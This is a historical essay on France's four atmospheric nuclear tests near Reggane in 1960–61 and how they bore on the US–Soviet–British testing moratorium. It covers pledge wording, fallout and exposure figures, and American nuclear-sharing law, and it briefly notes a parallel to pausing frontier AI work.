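# French Nuclear Tests in the Sahara and the Testing Moratorium of 1958–1961

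## The halt in testing and whom it bound

From November 1958 to August 1961, the three countries that then had nuclear weapons, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, stopped testing them. This moratorium was voluntary. Each government announced its halt separately and on its own terms, without a treaty or any common text. France did not take part, and it exploded four atomic bombs in the Algerian Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, its government cited the French explosions among its reasons.

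The episode raises the question of how much a capable party can damage a halt it never joined. The same question applies to a pause in work on the most capable AI models (frontier AI). In the testing moratorium, the answer depended partly on the wording of the promises, because the three governments never settled what a test by a fourth country would mean for those promises.

### Tests, yield and fallout

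A nuclear test is a trial explosion that shows weapon designers whether a device works and how large its yield is. Yield is the energy released, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons of TNT). An American intelligence estimate of September 1959, the U.S. State Department's *Probable Soviet Position on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, shows roughly what a country that already had the bomb still wanted from testing. Soviet designers could by then produce yields from under 3 kilotons to 8 megatons. More tests would help them develop light battlefield weapons, warheads that needed less uranium or plutonium, "clean" devices that gave off less radioactivity, and weapons with yields above 8 megatons. Tests would also help them study high-altitude explosions relevant to missile defence. The analysts thought the Soviet Union would consider these gains desirable but not pressing.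 A country without the bomb is in a different position, because its designers can hardly be sure their device works before they first test it.

Most of the early explosions were atmospheric tests, which spread radioactive debris, or fallout, over great distances. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 of them by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. The American "Bravo" shot of 1954 had a yield of fifteen megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear weapons program, denied that atmospheric testing harmed anyone's health, while its internal studies raised concerns about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in the food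 supply. In 2001, an American government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

An underground test, in a shaft or tunnel, is meant to contain its fallout. It also shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so other countries have trouble telling the two apart. The treaty talks stalled over this problem for years.

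### The promises of 1958

The Soviet government was the first to suspend testing, doing so unilaterally on 31 March 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent messages to President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asking the "powers now possessing nuclear weapons" to follow, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *End of Nuclear Tests* (1958). He added that the Soviet Union would consider itself free to resume testing if they continued. Eisenhower replied in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished a test series of unprecedented intensity and had kept its right to test again "in small type". The United States went ahead with a test series that was about to begin.

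That summer scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. According to Burr and Montford's summary of their report, the scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) to suspend American testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States might then extend the suspension year by year if an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress. Britain made a matching offer.

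Eisenhower addressed "other nations which have tested nuclear weapons", and Khrushchev had used nearly the same phrase in April. In 1958 both phrases described only three countries, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France was developing a bomb but had not yet tested one, so it could join the group only by testing, which its members were promising not to do.

The Soviet government rejected the one-year term as a trick to give the Americans just enough time to analyse their last tests and prepare the next. It had resumed testing in the autumn, and all three countries hurried through a last round of explosions in September and October. In a statement that its UN representative, Sobolev (1958), circulated in *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, the Soviet government counted some fifty American explosions since March and claimed the right to match the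 American and British total one for one. It added that the two Western governments should have no "illusions" that they could decide when the Soviet Union tested.

The Geneva test-ban conference opened on 31 October, and the United States stopped testing that day, with its current series unfinished. The Soviet Union set off two more devices, both small, on 1 and 3 November. The AEC announced them on 7 November. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued the same day, said that the Soviet action relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer, but that he would continue the suspension "for the time being". Britain took the same position.

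The Soviet Union's reasons for firing those two shots are unclear. In their detailed history of the negotiations, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) think Moscow was most likely warning that it would not accept a cut-off date chosen by the West, and trying to frighten Western governments into the Soviet version of a ban. They found no public evidence of any further Soviet test until the autumn of 1961. Earl Voss, a writer of the time, maintained that the US Defense Department had come to believe in secret Soviet tests, but the suspicious seismic signals behind that belief were inconclusive.

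The Soviet Union had tested after the halt's starting date, and Britain and the United States had declared themselves released, but the halt still went ahead. Eisenhower and Macmillan decided in November 1958 not to test. The conditions in the later promises likewise determined when a government could test without breaking its word, but the government still had to decide whether to do so. Macmillan told Parliament in 1959 that the Soviet shots had "formally released" Britain and America, and that neither had since formally declared that it would refrain from testing for as long as the conference lasted. His answer appears in Hansard, Parliament's official record, as *Nuclear Tests*.

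### A conference of three

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were also the only members of the Geneva conference, which a representative of the UN Secretary-General attended. They aimed to replace their informal promises with a treaty, but soon had to discuss other countries as well. A ban among three countries would lose value if a fourth, fifth or nth country built and tested its own weapons, which diplomats called the "nth country problem".

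The Soviet delegation presented a short draft treaty at the first meeting. Article 1 named the three governments and committed them not to test. Article 2 committed them "to promote the assumption by all other States in the world of an undertaking" to the same effect. The draft had no provision for what would happen if they failed to persuade other states. Jacobson and Stein think Article 2 could only mean that the three would have had some duty to get their allies, and neutral countries too, to renounce testing. That meant France and China immediately, and perhaps West Germany later. On this reading, the Americans and British would have had to answer for France, and the Soviet Union for China. Neither France nor China was at the talks. The American delegates even had instructions not to mention the People's Republic of China, although a control system would need posts on Chinese soil to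 detect tests in the Soviet Union reliably.

David Ormsby-Gore, the British delegate, asked whether the treaty would lapse if another state tested despite the three powers' best efforts. He got only a vague remark in response from the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin.

The Western governments rejected Article 2 because such a duty conflicted with their ideas of how sovereign states deal with one another, and because they were uneasy about France. The delegates settled on much weaker terms: a mention of the problem in the preamble, a provision for other states to join, and a promise in Article I to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a nuclear test anywhere. The promise ruled out giving another country technical or material help with a test, but none of the three would be in breach if a country tested on its own.

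In these early weeks the negotiators also had to decide when the treaty would take effect. The Western side wanted a treaty that any state could join, while the Soviet draft mentioned only the three negotiating powers. Tsarapkin accepted this once he was assured that the treaty would take effect as soon as the three had ratified it. Jacobson and Stein suppose that known French opposition to a ban lay partly behind the Soviet stand. If so, the reasoning was sound as far as it went, because waiting for France to ratify would have given the French government a veto. But a treaty that took effect without France would not bind it, so Ormsby-Gore's question remained unanswered.

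The conference produced no treaty for France to join or reject. The delegates spent 1959 arguing over inspections. Soviet officials hinted at three a year on their territory, while the Western side was sure it needed many more but was not ready to say how many. Even the mild clause about helping other countries therefore never came into force, and the halt continued to depend on the separate announcements.

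Soviet leaders argued that an ally's nuclear test could endanger a test ban. The Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) is a translation of a message that a Soviet diplomat handed to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, on 26 June 1959. China had asked for a sample atomic bomb and design data. The Soviet party leaders declined for the time being, arguing in part that, once a ban was signed, a Chinese test would probably give Western countries "grounds to abrogate the testing accord" and to blame the Soviet Union for destroying it. The reason was convenient, since Jacobson and Stein suspect that Moscow also feared a stronger China and a war of China's making. Still, the Soviet leaders assumed that the opposing bloc would blame an ally's explosion on the ally's protector, and French tests posed the same problem for the Western powers. Nine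 weeks later the Soviet government published a pledge with a condition to which the same logic could apply.

### "The Western Powers"

The one-year American suspension was due to end on 31 October 1959. On 26 August the State Department announced an extension to the end of December; Time reported that Eisenhower had overruled the Defense Department and the AEC. His choice was limited, because his administration had asked Congress for no money for weapons tests in that budget year. Jacobson and Stein judge that the United States could not have run a significant series in 1959 and probably not in the first half of 1960. Khrushchev was also about to visit, and a session of the UN General Assembly was about to open. On 27 August Britain announced that it would not test as long as "useful discussions" continued at Geneva. Hansard (1959) records a minister using the same formula in the Commons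 a month earlier.

The Soviet pledge followed on 28 August. In the English text that the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed in *Atom Tests* (1959), the Soviet government resolved not to resume nuclear explosions "if the Western Powers do not resume tests of atomic and hydrogen weapons", and said it would be free of the pledge only if they did. The pledge had no expiry date and did not depend on progress at Geneva, which made it the firmest of the three promises. It was also the only one whose condition might cover French tests. Eisenhower's original offer would have lapsed if the Soviet Union tested, but not if France did.

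The wording of the August pledge leaves unclear whether a first French test counted. France was a Western power in the ordinary sense and a member of NATO. But a country can "resume" only what it has done before, and France had never tested. This argument is weaker for the second French test than for the first. Soviet usage also suggests that the condition did not cover France. The statement of October 1958 described the "Western Powers" as exploding bombs "on an ever-increasing scale", which can only have meant the United States and Britain. However, the Soviet drafters could have named those two countries in the condition, as they did a few lines later when they offered to sign a permanent ban with "the American and British Governments".

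*A Test of Good Faith* (1959), in the Chinese government's English-language weekly Peking Review, treated the pledge as a challenge to Washington and London and separately noted African opposition to the French plans. French officials responded within a day that the pledge did not bind France, as The Press reported in *French Bomb* (1959). American intelligence analysts considered what the Soviet Union would do if it signed a controlled ban and then found that it badly needed to test. They expected it to use "some gambit such as accusing a Western power of breaking the agreement".

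The Soviet government could have cleared the matter up that autumn, when the General Assembly debated the coming Sahara test. Its delegate repeated the pledge, including the condition, and said that a French test "would not contribute to the success of the Geneva talks", but he did not say whether it would release the Soviet Union from the pledge. Jacobson and Stein draw attention to this omission. It was unlikely to be an oversight, since the debate was about the French test. Perhaps Soviet leaders had not made up their minds. The vague wording did them no harm and left them free to overlook a French bomb or act on it when it came.

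The American promise expired at the end of 1959. On 29 December, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower blamed Soviet experts for the poor state of the talks and announced that the United States would consider itself free to test once the month ended, though it would give notice first. In January, R. A. Butler, answering for the prime minister, was asked whether Britain would propose a joint undertaking not to resume testing. He declined, according to Hansard (1960), and repeated the line about useful discussions. None of the three governments resumed testing, but at the start of 1960 the United States was committed only to giving notice, Britain's restraint depended on the talks, and the Soviet Union's depended on the conduct of "the Western Powers".

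France set off its first bomb six weeks later. The next day, the correspondent Frank Olivier reported from Washington in *Western Summit Position Eroded By Test* that, to many people there, the test seemed mainly to have made that spring's summit meeting harder and given Russia an excuse to resume testing "if she chooses". The Soviet Union did not resume testing that year, but in May 1961 it warned that French tests might lead it to do so.

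## Why France tested and what its four explosions achieved

France decided to build a bomb, and set the date of its first test, before the moratorium began. The work started under the Fourth Republic, which governed France from 1946 to 1958. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on bomb programmes, official approval came only in late 1954, after France had lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu and then Indochina. By then France was well advanced in its effort to make plutonium for a bomb. The G-1 reactor at Marcoule, in southern France, started up in 1956 and could produce 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about two bombs of the Nagasaki type.

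In the autumn of 1956, France and Britain sent troops to Egypt to seize the Suez Canal, but American pressure forced them to withdraw. According to South African History Online's *25 April 1961*, France lost faith that its allies would defend French interests, so having its own bomb seemed vital. Ministers had already approved the programme two years earlier, but Suez probably helped it survive. French governments changed often in those years, and none stopped the work.

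France chose a test site near Reggane, an oasis town in the Algerian Sahara, in 1957, according to a history of French testing that Burrows, Norris and colleagues wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. In April 1958 the government set a goal of testing in the first quarter of 1960. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June, and his government confirmed the date on 22 July. Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests a month later, so France did not choose the date to disrupt the moratorium.

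The prospect of a halt may still have hurried French officials. Makhijani (2022), in *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of French Nuclear Testing in Algeria*, reports that the French Atomic Energy Commission also looked for sites in France itself. It found a suitable one, but surveying it would have taken too long, because France wanted to announce its intention to test before the three powers agreed to stop. This account is hard to reconcile with France's choice of Reggane in 1957, but a government that expected a ban had good reason to announce its plans first.

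De Gaulle inherited the bomb programme and made it part of a broader idea of national independence, in which a country that relied on another for its ultimate defence could not fully decide its own policy. His prime minister, Michel Debré, said on 16 August 1959 that France needed the power to make itself heard, or agreements between the "very great Powers" would crush it. The three-power talks at Geneva were aiming at such an agreement. Claude Corea, the delegate of Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), brought up Debré's remark in a UN debate that November, recorded in the United Nations' *Question of French nuclear tests in the Sahara*. De Gaulle was also wary of foreign help, and in 1963 he declined American nuclear assistance because, he argued, it would come with conditions.

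### The price of stopping

A test ban would have prevented the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from making some improvements to their weapons, but it would have prevented France from proving that it had a working bomb at all. French governments argued, self-servingly but accurately, that a ban without nuclear disarmament would leave the three existing arsenals intact and make the three powers' lead permanent.

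In August 1959 French officials still seemed to leave some room for a treaty. The Press reported that they dismissed the new Soviet pledge as not binding on France and told reporters that France considered itself free to prepare its explosion "before an agreement" at Geneva. This wording could suggest that a signed agreement would change matters. Jules Moch, the French disarmament delegate, ruled that out in the General Assembly's First Committee on 4 November (United Nations, *Summary record of the 1043rd meeting*, 1959).

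Corea had the "clear impression" from Moch that France would not join a test ban until all the nuclear powers had agreed on a scheme for nuclear disarmament. He pointed out that such a scheme went well beyond a test ban, because the powers would also have to stop making nuclear weapons and destroy their stockpiles. Later in the same speech, he called the French condition "total nuclear disarmament".

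These demands differ because three governments could sign a disarmament scheme long before they had scrapped their last warhead. But even a signed scheme was unattainable in 1959, when the Geneva delegates could not agree on inspections for a test ban. A hidden warhead produces no seismic signal, so checking that a country had destroyed its stockpile would have required much more intrusive inspection than a test ban would, and the Soviet Union was already resisting intrusive inspection. Nor could any one government have satisfied France by itself. If the United States had offered to give up its whole arsenal, France would still have been free to test until the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same.

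Moch may have meant what he said. According to the United Nations record of the 9 November debate, one critic of the French plan found it paradoxical that France was about to test when Moch himself had urged the committee to give high priority to prohibiting the development of nuclear weapons. On the day of the first explosion, the French government again gave disarmament as its final aim and blamed the failure of disarmament talks for its decision to arm. Burrows and colleagues compare this with a 1987 statement by Jacques Chirac, then prime minister, that France would stop testing when the United States and the Soviet Union had as many warheads as France did. Over those 27 years the condition changed from disarmament to equal numbers, but nobody met it and France kept testing, so in practice it amounted to a refusal to stop testing.

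Corea made the best case for waiting. He accepted that France had an "absolute right" to make a bomb, and thought nobody would have criticised a French test in 1958, when the other powers were exploding bombs all over the world. He asked only that France let the Geneva talks finish. If they failed, he argued, France could test along with everyone else, so it would lose nothing by waiting.

That was true only if the talks failed. If they succeeded, France would have had to carry out its first test in defiance of a treaty that both its main allies had signed. Progress at Geneva therefore gave a government determined to have the bomb a reason to test sooner. Corea also doubted that France would stop after one explosion, because equality with the other powers required the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. France tested one in 1968 and carried out its last nuclear test in 1996.

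### Four explosions near Reggane

In *Defense of French nuclear tests* (1960), a clip from INA, the French broadcasting archive, Moch defended the choice of the Sahara by saying it was "deserted and much closer than the atolls at the antipodes of France". Distance was only part of the reason. According to Burrows and colleagues, French planners had ruled out the Pacific atolls because they lacked an airfield, and the Kerguelen Islands in the Indian Ocean because they were too remote and had poor weather.

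The firing ground was at Hammoudia, southwest of Reggane. The French named each test after the gerboise, or jerboa, a small desert rodent, and added a colour. The first three colours were those of the French flag.

| Test | Date | Published yield | Method | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerboise Bleue | 13 February 1960 | 60–70 kilotons | Tower, about 100 m high | Proof that the bomb worked; weapon effects |
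| Gerboise Blanche | 1 April 1960 | 3–4 kilotons | Ground level | A smaller device |
| Gerboise Rouge | 27 December 1960 | 2–3 kilotons | Tower, about 50 m high | Effects on equipment and animals; military exercise |
| Gerboise Verte | 25 April 1961 | 0.7–1.2 kilotons | Tower, about 50 m high | Military exercise on contaminated ground |

The published yields differ for all four tests. For Bleue, Makhijani gives 70 kilotons, while Billaud and Journé give 65. Pierre Billaud, a weapons scientist who worked on the French bomb, also put Blanche at 4 kilotons instead of the usual 3, according to Wikiwand's *Gerboise Blanche*. Atomic Archive's *Gerboise Rouge* lists 3 kilotons for a test that other lists put at 2. Makhijani also cites a total of 73 kilotons for the series, but if Bleue yielded 70, that would leave only 3 for the other tests, which is too little. The total fits better if Bleue yielded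 65 kilotons and the higher figures for the others are right. The series released about one two-hundredth of the energy of the American "Bravo" shot of 1954.

Sources also disagree about how the Blanche device was detonated. Burrows and colleagues report that all four devices exploded on towers, but Makhijani counts three tower shots and one surface burst, and other descriptions of Blanche also place the device at ground level. The difference matters for fallout because an explosion on the ground throws up large amounts of soil, which comes down nearby as radioactive debris.

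Bleue, France's first test, was about three times as powerful as the first American or British test. Its yield seems to have been close to what the designers intended. A document published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, mentions an unevaluated American intelligence report of January 1959 about a French plan for a 60-kiloton tower shot in the Sahara. The information came from employees of an American firm that made equipment for nuclear tests.

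Blanche was diplomatically awkward because it exploded on the tenth day of Khrushchev's state visit to France, which ran from 23 March to 3 April 1960. It is unclear whether de Gaulle meant anything by the timing, but his government did not consider the visit a reason to delay the test by three days, even though the moratorium depended on Khrushchev's restraint.

A crisis in Algeria probably determined the date of Verte. France had been fighting Algerian nationalists since 1954, and in April 1961 four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized power in Algiers. A nuclear device was waiting at Hammoudia, also in Algeria. In the common version of the story, told by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), scientists rushed the explosion to keep a working bomb away from the rebel generals. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) treats this as an open question.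 A remark by Yves Rocard, a physicist in the bomb programme, supports the story. The website Cockpit DZ quotes him as saying that the team took no elementary precautions over the weather because it wanted to rid the site of any atomic bomb and make it less interesting to the rebels.

Preparations for the test were already under way when the coup began, so the coup may have determined the date, but it was not the reason for the test. Verte went badly as an experiment. Its yield fell below the 6 to 18 kilotons its designers had expected, and a sandstorm hid even the flash. Bad weather can spoil measurements, but it does not weaken a nuclear explosion, so the low yield must have had another cause, such as a fault in the device. The Soviet government complained about French testing within weeks, but as far as anyone can tell, the test's date was determined by the coup and not by anything that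 had happened at Geneva.

### From a tower to a bomber

A country learns most from its first successful nuclear explosion. In a plutonium bomb, conventional explosives must squeeze a plutonium core very evenly from all sides, within millionths of a second, so that a nuclear chain reaction can run through it. Designers can practise the squeezing without plutonium, but only a nuclear explosion shows whether the core releases as much energy as they calculated, and France got that result from its first test, Bleue.

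France could do this quickly partly because other countries had done it first. *13 février 1960, la France entre dans le cercle des puissances nucléaires*, an article on the French military site Theatrum Belli, judges that the French device weighed about as much as its American predecessor but had a much higher yield. It attributes this to knowledge built up since 1945, including data published under Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and French observation of American measurements. French officers had also visited the American test site in Nevada. The three powers' moratorium came too late to prevent France from learning from their earlier tests.

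After Gerboise Bleue, the French moved on to smaller devices because a bomb carried by an aircraft has to fit underneath it and survive the flight, while a device tested on a tower can be heavy and delicate. They used the later tests to study how explosions affected equipment and how troops might operate on contaminated ground.

France wanted a bomb for the Mirage IV, a supersonic bomber. Its military spending plans for 1960–65 called for a first operational force of these aircraft, each carrying a fission bomb of about 50 kilotons, a yield Bleue had already exceeded. Burrows and colleagues think the planned weapon was probably the AN 11, a plutonium bomb derived from the Reggane devices. France tested a prototype on 1 May 1962 and began full-scale production in 1963. When the moratorium ended, France had shown that it could set off a nuclear explosion but did not yet have a nuclear force.

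The four tests also brought France little closer to a hydrogen bomb. France needed eight more years to explode one, longer than the other powers had taken. Billaud and Journé blame the French authorities, who did not support thermonuclear research until 1966, and say a tip from a foreign source sped up the final success. Despite its quick start, France carried out about 20 tests for each type of weapon in its arsenal up to 1988, Burrows and colleagues calculate, compared with six to eight for each modern American warhead.

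### The move underground

France carried out its first underground test, Agate, on 7 November 1961, in the granite of the Hoggar mountains in southern Algeria. The moratorium had ended two months earlier, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, so every French explosion during the moratorium was atmospheric.

In January 1960, three weeks before Bleue, a small French team secretly toured Corsica in search of an underground test site and settled on an abandoned silver mine. Corsicans of all political parties protested, and the government dropped the plan by June. Planners wanted to test underground partly because the nuclear powers were pressing for an end to atmospheric explosions. One French official noted that a site in Corsica would have a political advantage with African governments. Planners also feared losing the Sahara if Algeria became independent. That fear explains their interest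 in Corsica but not their final choice of the Hoggar, which was also in Algeria. The Evian Accords of March 1962, which ended the Algerian War, allowed France to use both Saharan test sites until 1967, according to Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East.

Four of the 13 underground tests in Algeria were "not fully contained", according to a French parliamentary report that Makhijani cites. The worst was Béryl, the test of the AN 11 prototype on 1 May 1962. A radioactive cloud escaped from the mountain in front of about 2,000 spectators, including two French ministers, who fled.

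After Béryl, French officers considered returning to atmospheric tests. Evidence of this emerged only recently, after a 2021 book on contamination in French Polynesia led President Emmanuel Macron to order an unprecedented opening of French nuclear archives. An article in The Conversation uses some of the released files to show that at least three senior officers, including General Jean Thiry, who ran the test sites, expected an atmospheric explosion at Reggane in 1964. Algeria's first president, Ahmed Ben Bella, repeatedly asked France not to carry out such tests. In May 1964 de Gaulle refused to guarantee that France would not do so, and he was still discussing atmospheric tests with his cabinet at the end of that year.

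The explosion never took place, but the plan shows that principle had little to do with France's move underground. France accepted no limit on atmospheric testing, even after the three powers banned it among themselves in 1963. The same article dates France's decision to switch to underground testing to December 1961, which may refer to a formal decision, since the underground test Agate had taken place a month earlier.

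### Fallout and exposure near Reggane

By a later official French count, 42,000 people lived within 500 kilometres of the firing points near Reggane, so "deserted" overstated how empty the area was. After Bleue, a strip about 150 kilometres long was radioactive enough to give a person in the open at least 0.1 millisieverts an hour. The millisievert measures the radiation dose to the body, and the annual limit used for the tests was 50. At a constant dose rate, a person at the edge of the strip would have received a tenth of that limit in about two days. But the radiation was fading, and three weeks later the strip had shrunk to about 20 kilometres.

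Most of what is known about doses comes from a 2002 French parliamentary report. Makhijani reads the highest recorded external dose from one of its charts as 100 millisieverts at Bleue and Rouge, about 60 at Blanche and about 50 at Verte. At least one person at each test therefore received the annual limit or more. Typical doses were much lower. Conscripts took part in exercises near the explosion point soon after Verte, and the French authorities estimated that the infantry among them received about 2 millisieverts.

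According to the report, 102 of nearly 25,000 people received doses above 50 millisieverts across all French tests in Algeria. Béryl accounted for essentially all the doses above 100 millisieverts and most of those between 20 and 100. On these figures, this single failed underground test did more harm than the four atmospheric tests.

These figures cover only external radiation, not radioactive material that people breathed in, swallowed or absorbed through wounds, so some of the 17,750 people listed as unexposed may have received a dose. Nobody has independently confirmed the official estimates. Independent researchers who calculated doses from the French tests in Polynesia generally got higher results than the official ones, in some cases many times higher, mostly because of internal doses. That is a reason to distrust the Algerian figures, though it does not show how far off they are.

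The evidence left in the ground is stronger. In 1999 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, found contamination at all four explosion sites. It was worst at Bleue and Blanche, where the heat had melted the sand into black, glassy lumps that still held more than a million becquerels of plutonium per kilogram. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) According to Wikiwand's summary of the IAEA's findings, fallout from Blanche stretched more than six kilometres to the southwest, while fallout from the other three tests stayed within circles less than a kilometre across.

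Makhijani estimates that tests in the Reggane area scattered about 10 kilograms of plutonium, roughly 90 percent of it from the four explosions. Much of the rest came from 35 smaller experiments that the French carried out where Verte had exploded. They also buried contaminated vehicles and equipment under a few centimetres of sand, and Algerian witnesses say that local people, unaware of the danger, dug up most of it and took it away.

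The archives opened since 2021 have so far added little to this. Most of the released files concern Polynesia, and The Conversation's account of the Algerian files covers French plans for Reggane but gives no new dose figures for the people who lived there. Some military and diplomatic files from the period remain closed. The best-known document on the spread of the fallout is a map that the French Defence Ministry declassified in 2013. It shows debris from Bleue over much of the Sahara and as far as West Africa.

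The gaps in the records matter for compensation. Since 2010, French law has allowed people made ill by the tests in Algeria or Polynesia to claim it. By March 2019, 1,476 people had applied, 49 of them from Algeria.

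## How the United States and Britain treated the French programme

The United States and Britain, which were parties to the moratorium and allies of France, did little to stop the French tests and gave France almost no help with its bomb. They were reluctant to press France to stop testing mainly because they wanted other things from de Gaulle. They withheld help largely because of American law.

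### American law and the British exception

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, barred American officials from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Congress loosened the rules for allies in 1954 and again in July 1958.

The 1958 amendment set up two levels of cooperation. At the lower level, an ally could learn how to use American nuclear weapons and defend itself against them, and could receive some of the equipment that aircraft and missiles need to carry them. At the higher level, an ally could obtain weapon designs, weapon parts and nuclear material for bombs, but only if it had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained at the time that a country had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself,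 with its own laboratories, factories and test site, and would not qualify by testing a few bombs.

Britain was the only American ally that met that standard. It signed an agreement with Washington on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law. The text appears in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959). By April 1960 Britain had received weapon blueprints, plutonium and uranium-235, according to The Press' *Sharing Atom Secrets* (1960).

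France wanted the same treatment. Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's secretary-general, wrote in a memorandum that he understood Washington was ready to offer it. State Department officials called this "entirely incorrect" in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* and worried that it would mislead de Gaulle about the mood in Congress.

The first French test did not change the position. Livingston Merchant, the senior State Department official for Europe, had expected this. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Merchant)*, he told the secretary of state in 1959 that France would not be a nuclear power until long after it exploded its Sahara bomb. Four days after the explosion, Eisenhower's staff prepared him for a reporter who might ask whether France now qualified for information as Britain did. The draft answer in *Briefing Paper for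 President's Press Conference* (1960), from the archive of the human rights group ICAAD, was that "many factors" were involved and that Eisenhower did not care to go into detail. The paper also repeated a White House statement that no amendment to the act was before Congress or in preparation.

The law therefore gave France a reason to continue testing. To qualify for American weapon designs, France first had to show that it could build an arsenal without them. A country that joined a test ban before it had developed several weapons would probably never have met the 1958 standard.

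De Gaulle's policy towards NATO was another obstacle. He refused to let the United States store nuclear weapons in France unless the French government controlled their use, and American officials told reporters in April 1960 that his refusal stood in the way of a wider agreement. Merchant thought de Gaulle's real aim was for France to lead the West jointly with the United States and Britain.

### What the two agreements with France covered

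The United States did sign two nuclear agreements with France in these years, and neither covered the design or testing of a bomb.

On 7 May 1959 the United States agreed to sell France a fixed quantity of enriched uranium over ten years. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the agreement, the uranium was for a land-based prototype of a submarine engine. France had to build the reactor itself. The devices exploded at Reggane did not use this uranium but plutonium from French reactors. France was still building its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, and the CIA predicted in a report that the plant would produce small quantities of weapons-grade uranium only by 1965.

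The other agreement, on training French forces in the use of nuclear weapons, took longer. On 8 April 1960, a week after the second French test, the American AEC authorised the State Department to negotiate it. The embassy in Paris received instructions to begin the next day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the opening of the talks. The two governments signed on 27 July 1961, five weeks before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

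The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), the record of a public hearing on 12 September, contains the agreement's full text. Article II let each government give the other classified information for drawing up defence plans, training people to use nuclear weapons and defend against them, assessing potential enemies' capabilities, and developing delivery systems compatible with the weapons they carried. Article III let the United States transfer equipment that was part of a weapon system but not of the weapon itself. A Defense Department witness, Gerald Johnson, gave as examples control mechanisms in an aircraft, the pylons and lugs that attach a bomb to it, and dummy bombs for training. He knew of no plans for such transfers. Article IV ruled out the transfer of weapons, their non-nuclear parts and nuclear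 material.

| Agreement | What the United States could supply | What it could not supply |
|---|---|---|
| With Britain, 3 July 1958, as later extended | Weapon designs; plutonium and uranium-235 | Complete nuclear weapons |
| With France, 7 May 1959 | Enriched uranium for a prototype submarine reactor on land | Material or information for bombs |
| With France, 27 July 1961 | Information on planning, training and delivery; some equipment for aircraft and missiles | Weapons, weapon parts, nuclear material, or help with design or testing |

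In practice, French aircrews would learn how to load an American bomb, check it on the ground and monitor it in flight. The United States would keep the bombs until a war. It already had nearly identical agreements with West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, none of which had a bomb programme. France resented being treated like any other NATO member.

John Pastore, the committee's vice chairman, asked U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department whether the agreement altered the policy of not helping France to develop and test nuclear weapons. Johnson said it did not, and that the United States still tried to discourage its allies from building their own nuclear weapons.

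Some of the assurances had limits. Johnson testified that no information would pass that would "substantially assist" the French in designing or making weapons, and the law forbade equipment transfers only if they would contribute "significantly" to that work. Some of the training would probably have been useful to French crews who later carried French bombs. But this help concerned using weapons, and the Defense Department and the AEC had to approve each release of information jointly. Under an order that Kennedy signed on 10 August 1961, the president then had 15 days to stop it.

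The United States could not have transferred anything under the agreement during the moratorium. The agreement needed congressional clearance, and Kennedy sent it to Congress only on 7 September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. He asked for quick action because of the crisis over Berlin. The agreement entered into force on 9 October, according to UNT Libraries' catalogue entry for the treaty, *Atomic energy, cooperation in operation of atomic weapons systems for mutual defense*.

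### Eisenhower's sympathy for de Gaulle

Eisenhower disliked the legal limits on nuclear help to allies. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 417th Meeting of the National Security Council* records a long debate on France in August 1959. Douglas Dillon of the State Department saw no chance that Congress would allow direct nuclear help to France, but he thought it might accept an arrangement through several countries together. Eisenhower wanted to try that. He compared the Western allies to men fighting with bows and arrows whose friend had pistols and would not share them, though the enemy already had pistols. He called it silly to deny the allies modern weapons and thought the Joint Committee "singularly unenlightened".

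American officials sympathised with France's wish to have the bomb but objected to de Gaulle's methods. In March 1959 he withdrew French naval forces from NATO command. He also refused to accept American-controlled weapons in France, which left nine American squadrons there without the nuclear bombs they needed. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* reports that Robert Murphy of the State Department told the British ambassador in May 1959 that the squadrons would have to move to other NATO bases if France did not give way. Eisenhower told the August meeting that neither de Gaulle nor anyone else was going to blackmail him.

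Nobody in the released parts of that debate proposed trying to stop the Sahara test. The participants argued about how far to support France in Algeria, who should pay for French military equipment, and whether the United States could help the French bomb programme. A few passages on nuclear cooperation remain secret, so it is unclear from the published record whether anyone raised the test.

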